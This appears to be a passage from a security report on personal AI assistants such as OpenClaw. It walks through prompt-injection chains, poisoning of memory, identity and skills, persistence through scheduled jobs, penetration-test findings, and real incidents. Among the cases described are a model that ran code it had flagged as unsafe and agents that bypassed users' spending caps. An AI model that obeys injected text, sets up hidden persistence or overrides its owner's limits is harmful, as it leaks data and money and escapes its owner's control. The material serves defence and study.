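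A sandbox would have restricted what HiddenLayer's script could touch. It can't protect data the assistant is supposed to access, so even in a perfect sandbox, an assistant can still forward invoices with its mail tool. Owners also tend to weaken the sandbox for convenience. According to OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated*, a folder shared with the sandbox is writable unless the owner marks it read-only, and sharing Docker's control socket effectively gives the sandbox control of the whole machine. A sandbox also usually lacks programs and files the assistant expects, so the owner has to decide which to add.

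Human approval keeps the assistant flexible but takes up the owner's time. OpenClaw's approvals apply to commands in addition to its tool policy, so a command the policy permits can still need confirmation. OpenClaw describes the approvals as a guardrail that can't account for every way a program might load other code. A mail or payment tool that doesn't use the command line needs its own confirmation step.

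As with changes to memory, approval works best when the assistant asks for it at only a few points. Here, it should ask before data or money leaves, for example when it emails a new recipient or pays a new account. The approval request should show the exact recipient, content and attachments. In the invoice attack, an owner who saw three invoices addressed to a stranger would probably refuse.

The plumber's changed bank account is harder to catch because the name, amount and job all look right. The owner needs to know that the account number differs from the one used last time and came from an email that arrived overnight. A harness can show that only if it has tracked the number from the email to the payment, as CaMeL's interpreter does.

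## Tests and attacks on complete assistants

Most studies of OpenClaw's security test one kind of attack or one component, as Wang and colleagues point out in their survey. A real attack can use several of an assistant's features in turn, and a control that stops one step may not stop the others.

### One email through the whole assistant

Suppose the owner of the example assistant has set up a Gmail trigger without custom routing, so each new email starts a run as the default agent. The sandbox and command approvals are off, as they are by default. A stranger posing as the plumber's office emails a request to save all correspondence about the boiler in a notes-service notebook that the stranger can also read. This attack is hypothetical, but researchers have demonstrated versions of each step separately.

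| Step | What the attacker gains | What could stop it | What the attacker can reach otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email starts a run | A place in the model's context, at a time the attacker chooses | A restricted reader agent or a list of accepted senders | All the default agent's tools, including the mailbox and command line |
| The assistant hands the job to a subagent | A task that looks like the owner's request | Denying the tool that starts subagents, or tracking where the task's text came from | Most of the parent's tools, in a context that may no longer contain the email |
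| The subagent saves emails as notes over MCP | A copy of private mail | Separate sessions for mail and notes, or a list of permitted notebooks | Any email the search finds |
| The assistant schedules a daily update | New mail every morning without sending another message | Denying the scheduling tool, or requiring the owner to approve new jobs | Each day's mail until someone finds the job |

The third step sends no email, so a rule that checks only the recipients of outgoing mail would miss the theft. The owner has already approved the notes service, so a prompt that named only the service would look harmless. For the owner to notice the theft, the prompt would have to show which notebook the assistant is writing to and who else can read it.

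An ordinary OpenClaw subagent lacks the scheduling tool, but it could tell its parent that the shared notes need a daily update. The parent could then create the scheduled job. This gives the parent another chance to refuse, unless the subagent creates the job from the command line.

If each of the four steps had an independent 50% chance of success, one email in 16 would complete the chain. But one in eight would leak private mail by the third step, so counting only completed chains would miss half the leaks.

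The restricted reader is the best single control because it has none of the tools the later steps need. It could still pass on the stranger's request in a summary, so the owner should also limit which notebooks the assistant can write to.

### Poisoning a live OpenClaw assistant

In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw with working connections to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and a computer's files. They checked results outside the model, for example by confirming that an email had arrived. The researchers owned all the accounts, and Stripe ran in test mode.

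The paper divides what OpenClaw keeps between sessions into three kinds of persistent state:

| Kind | Where OpenClaw keeps it | Example of poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The memory file | A false record that the owner routinely issues refunds in batches |
| Identity | Files describing the assistant, its owner and its rules | An attacker's address listed as the owner's backup location |
| Capability | Installed skills, which can include programs | A skill that looks up an internet address while its program deletes the assistant's workspace |

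Six of the 12 attack scenarios leaked private data, such as a passport scan, medical notes or login keys. The other six caused harm that is hard to undo, for example by refunding customers, ending a contract by email or permanently deleting mail.

The researchers first poisoned one kind of state, then sent a request that could trigger the harm, usually in a new session. After planting the false refund record, for example, they asked the assistant to do "the usual refund pass". They counted an attack as successful only if the assistant acted without asking for confirmation. They tested each model on 12 cases without poisoning and 76 with it, and averaged the results over five runs.

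| Model | No poisoning | Knowledge | Identity | Capability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 44.2% | 33.1% | 55.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 80.8% | 63.1% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 83.3% | 75.4% | 71.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 88.5% |

Wang, Tu and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the assistant's architecture rather than in any particular model. Their data support this only in part, because a more resistant model helped greatly against hostile text, though not against code that it ran without reading. Opus's 55.4% for capability averages two groups of cases. In 12 cases, the hostile instruction was in the skill's written description, and Opus followed it 3.3% of the time, compared with 75% for Sonnet. In the other 14, the harm was in a program supplied with the skill, and both models carried out the attack every time. GPT-5.4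 did somewhat better against the programs because it occasionally read one and refused to run it.

These rates don't show how often an attack emailed by a stranger would succeed. The researchers sent the poisoning instructions over Telegram, as an owner would, and an assistant is supposed to remember what its owner tells it. They also assumed a hostile skill was already installed. The researchers call their results a likely lower bound because an attacker could combine several kinds of poisoning, but that reasoning applies only to an attacker who can already change the assistant's files or skills.

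The researchers tried their defenses on Sonnet 4.5, the model with the highest success rates under poisoning.

| Defense | No poisoning | Knowledge | Identity | Capability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 26.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Facts about risks in the memory file | 8.3% | 35.8% | 36.2% | 76.9% |
| Safety rules in AGENTS.md | 13.3% | 55.0% | 49.2% | 75.4% |
| Safety checklist, installed but not loaded | 16.7% | 71.7% | 76.2% | 83.1% |
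| Safety checklist, loaded at the start of each session | 1.7% | 17.5% | 9.2% | 63.8% |

The checklist, a skill called GuardianClaw, has the model check before an action with serious consequences whether the owner clearly asked for the action and whether anyone could undo it. It helped little unless the researchers loaded it, because the model didn't open it on its own. Even when loaded, the checklist couldn't control what a program did after the model started it. Programs made up 14 of the 26 capability cases, or 54%, which probably explains most of the remaining 63.8%.

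In another test, a rule in AGENTS.md required the assistant to show the owner any lasting change to its memory or identity files and wait for approval. The success rate of hostile writes fell from an average of 87.0% to 5.0%. But the success rate of legitimate updates also fell, from 100% to at most 13.2% on every model, and the paper concludes that the rule effectively stops the assistant from learning.

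That conclusion is too strong. The rule required the model to wait for a reply, and the test apparently included no owner to give one, so many of the "blocked" updates may have been waiting for approval. The result does show that the models requested approval for almost everything, which an owner would soon find tiring.

### Penetration tests of two commercial agents

A penetration test is an authorized attempt to break into a system. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two that their team at IBM Research carried out in 2025 on unnamed proprietary agent products. The team wanted to know whether stricter coding standards and formal reviews had made these products safer than open-source agents, but found similar weaknesses.

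The first product repaired software on GitHub. When a developer tagged an issue, one group of agents studied it and recommended a fix, which a second group turned into code. An attacker needed only permission to open an issue. The testers hid instructions in a link with no visible text, so the agents read them but a developer looking at the issue would not notice them. If the issue contradicted the code, the assistant often relied on the issue, so false claims there could shape the recommendation passed to the second group.

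The assistant could run only commands on an approved list, but some of those could start other programs. The testers used this to take control of the assistant's container, which had access to stored copies of other customers' code. The company's monitoring didn't raise an alarm because the activity came from a trusted internal service.

The second product let customers build their own agents and run Python code. In one test, the model identified its code as possibly unsafe but wrote and ran it anyway. A debugging screen also let users run tools without involving the model. The container had unrestricted internet access and kept data between sessions, so one customer might have been able to read another's files.

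Both products ran code with excessive privileges and weak isolation. The team behind the GitHub assistant had assumed that a developer who tagged an issue consented to everything the agents did next. Someone who connects a Gmail trigger could make the same mistake, since letting email start a run doesn't mean consenting to every request in those emails. The study covers only two products and gives no success rates, but a better model wouldn't have fixed the weak isolation.

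Eykholt and colleagues also reviewed the design of OpenClaw's February 2026 code but did not run a penetration test. They found many layers of defense, including lists of approved senders, devices and tools. But the rules apply at several levels with complicated priorities, so an owner can write a valid policy that allows something they meant to forbid.

They were more concerned that OpenClaw's main session ran outside a sandbox by default, with the owner's privileges and access to its own code and settings. In theory, a hostile document could get the assistant to turn off its own protections. OpenClaw's later change to its gateway tool probably doesn't prevent this if the model has an unrestricted command line.

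### HiddenLayer's attack and later changes to OpenClaw

HiddenLayer's web-page attack, demonstrated in February 2026, combined several weaknesses in OpenClaw. The user only asked for a summary of the page. Text on the page imitated the tags OpenClaw used for the model's own reasoning and led the model to run the attacker's script, which added instructions to HEARTBEAT.md. These instructions made the assistant check the attacker's server for new orders at each heartbeat. The researchers used one such order to collect the user's login keys, which OpenClaw stored unencrypted.

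| Step in February 2026 | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The page imitated OpenClaw's reasoning tags | OpenClaw strips some special tokens from outside text, but that may not include these tags |
| The model ran a script without approval or a sandbox | The default settings still allow this |
| The script added instructions to HEARTBEAT.md | The running system no longer reads that file, but still loads other instruction files that a script could change |
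| The heartbeat repeated the instructions | A scheduled job has replaced the heartbeat, and a script could probably create another |

The original script would no longer gain a lasting foothold on a new installation, but an attacker could adapt it to use another file or a scheduled job. A sandbox or command approval could have stopped the script before it wrote anything.

Fixes also don't help owners who haven't installed them. HiddenLayer found more than 17,000 gateways on the public internet. About a third were running versions released before the fix for a flaw that let a web page take over the machine.

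The Decoder's *OpenClaw's OpenDoor problem is so bad* describes a Zenity Labs demonstration in which a manipulated document led OpenClaw to add the attacker's Telegram bot as a chat channel. The researchers used this channel to set up a task that rewrote the assistant's persona file every two minutes. They kept control even after the channel was removed. If such a task runs in the operating system's scheduler, deleting OpenClaw's scheduled jobs won't stop it.

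An attack can also cross from one MCP server to another. Paz's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes an attack in which Claude Desktop read a hostile calendar event through one extension and acted on it through another that could run programs. The security company LayerX calls this a "zero-click" attack, although the user had to ask Claude to deal with the calendar. Anthropic decided not to fix it at the time. An owner can prevent this attack by keeping the calendar and any extension that runs programs in separate sessions.

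The security company Darktrace showed how an intruder could keep control of an assistant after breaking into a computer by other means. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* (2026), a background service kept starting Claude Code, which read the attacker's jobs from a shared memory store and wrote back the results. It sent out a 1 GB file through Anthropic's servers, so the traffic looked like normal use of Claude Code. Darktrace hasn't seen anyone use this technique in a real attack.

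### Attacks outside the laboratory

Criminals have mostly used simpler methods than the ones in these demonstrations. In the clearest cases from 2026, they disguised ordinary malware as an MCP server or another add-on.

The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes two servers that posed as tools for cryptocurrency traders. They started a password stealer and a program that replaced copied wallet addresses with the attackers' own. The malware ran before the assistant called any tool, so an approval prompt for tool calls would have come too late. The attackers' addresses had received about $49,900, but that figure doesn't measure victims' losses, and nobody has published the number of victims. The operation also spread malware in other ways, so the MCP servers may account for only part of the money.

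In February, the security company Straiker reported that criminals had copied a legitimate MCP server for Oura ring health data and added malware that steals passwords and data from cryptocurrency wallets. They invented contributors to make the project look trustworthy and got it listed in a public registry, according to The Hacker News' *SmartLoader Attack Uses Trojanized Oura MCP Server to Deploy StealC Infostealer* (2026). The security company Island later found more than 800 malicious GitHub projects posing as skills or MCP servers. In Island's tests, Gemini and ChatGPT both recommended one of these projects first for a free Walmart server, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026). The tests don't show that a real user's assistant installed the malware.

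An attacker can also take over an add-on that owners already trust. Zanki (2026), in *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack*, reports that an OpenClaw memory plugin began stealing developers' credentials in September. According to SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer*, the malware ran when the gateway started and whenever the plugin recalled memories for a user's prompt. It also exposed the prompts to the attacker. Owners who had stayed on version 0.1.20 avoided the malicious releases, but there is no public count of owners who installed them.

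The confirmed case closest to the delegation problem involved two public bots. The Bankr service trades cryptocurrency on written instructions and creates a wallet for every X account that contacts it. In May, according to The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте*, an attacker posted a message in Morse code, which xAI's chatbot Grok decoded in a public reply. Bankr's bot treated the reply as a command and transferred about $200,000 from a wallet linked to Grok. Bankr had blocked commands in Grok's replies, but its developers hadn't carried the block over to the newest version. The attacker later returned 80% of the money.

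On 19 May, Bankr confirmed that an attacker had accessed 14 of its wallets and promised to repay the losses. The cause is less certain. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) quotes a security specialist who blamed the trust between Grok and Bankr's bot, but one victim suspected that the attacker had obtained the private keys some other way.

Malware stole the assistant's files from at least one OpenClaw owner. The Hacker News' *Infostealer Steals OpenClaw AI Agent Configuration Files and Gateway Tokens* (2026) reports that the stolen data included the gateway token and the keys for pairing devices. The malware searched for sensitive files in general and had no feature specific to OpenClaw. An attacker with the token could connect to the owner's gateway if it was reachable from the internet.

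Two further incidents involved real systems but no known losses:

- In February, someone released a tampered version of the coding assistant Cline that installed OpenClaw, and people downloaded it about 4,000 times. The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) reports that the installation didn't start the gateway. A researcher had found that a hostile GitHub issue could start a run of Cline's automated assistant and steal publishing credentials, but it isn't clear that the attacker got in this way.
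- In December, Alibaba Cloud admitted that its command-line tool had returned instructions for users' AI agents to reveal details about the computer and their own operating instructions. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the company called this a measure against automated abuse and said it would stop. There is no sign that any agent sent the data.

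There seem to be no public reports from 2026 of an attacker harming someone through a personal assistant's own subagents or scheduled jobs. Attackers may not need these methods while fake add-ons work so well. Such attacks could also go unnoticed, since OpenClaw deletes the session of an isolated scheduled run after 24 hours by default.

### What carries over to newer models

Attacks that rely on an obvious command in a document usually work less well on newer models, so the high success rates from early 2026 probably overstate that risk today. A newer model makes almost no difference to attacks that run code without involving the model. It wouldn't have stopped the fake MCP servers, for example, because the malware ran before the first tool call.

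Attackers can also disguise a harmful step as part of normal work. In July, researchers at the AI Now Institute hid instructions in a software library and asked coding assistants to check it for security problems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports that the attack got Claude Code (with Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) to run a malicious program. Both assistants were in modes that automatically run commands that appear safe.

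The security researcher Johann Rehberger exploited a newer model's caution. According to *Исследователь обошел защиту Claude Code, попросив ИИ пересказать содержание сайта* in the Russian magazine Хакер (2026), he asked Claude Code with Opus 5 to summarize a website that supplied its documents in an encoded archive. As he had expected, the model refused to run the unfamiliar decoder included with them and wrote its own. But the model's decoder loaded a malicious file from the archive. He tried three versions of the attack five times each, and each version succeeded three or four times. One version started a second copy of Claude Code with its own context and tools.

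Anthropic replied that the automatic mode worked as intended and was a convenience feature, not a complete security barrier. Rehberger recommends running such assistants in a container or virtual machine and restricting their outgoing network traffic.

Payment limits also need to be enforced outside the model. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (November 2026) reported that nine of ten frontier models tested by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale had bypassed their users' policies to lift spending caps. A cap set with the bank or payment service would still apply, as long as the assistant has no permission to change it.
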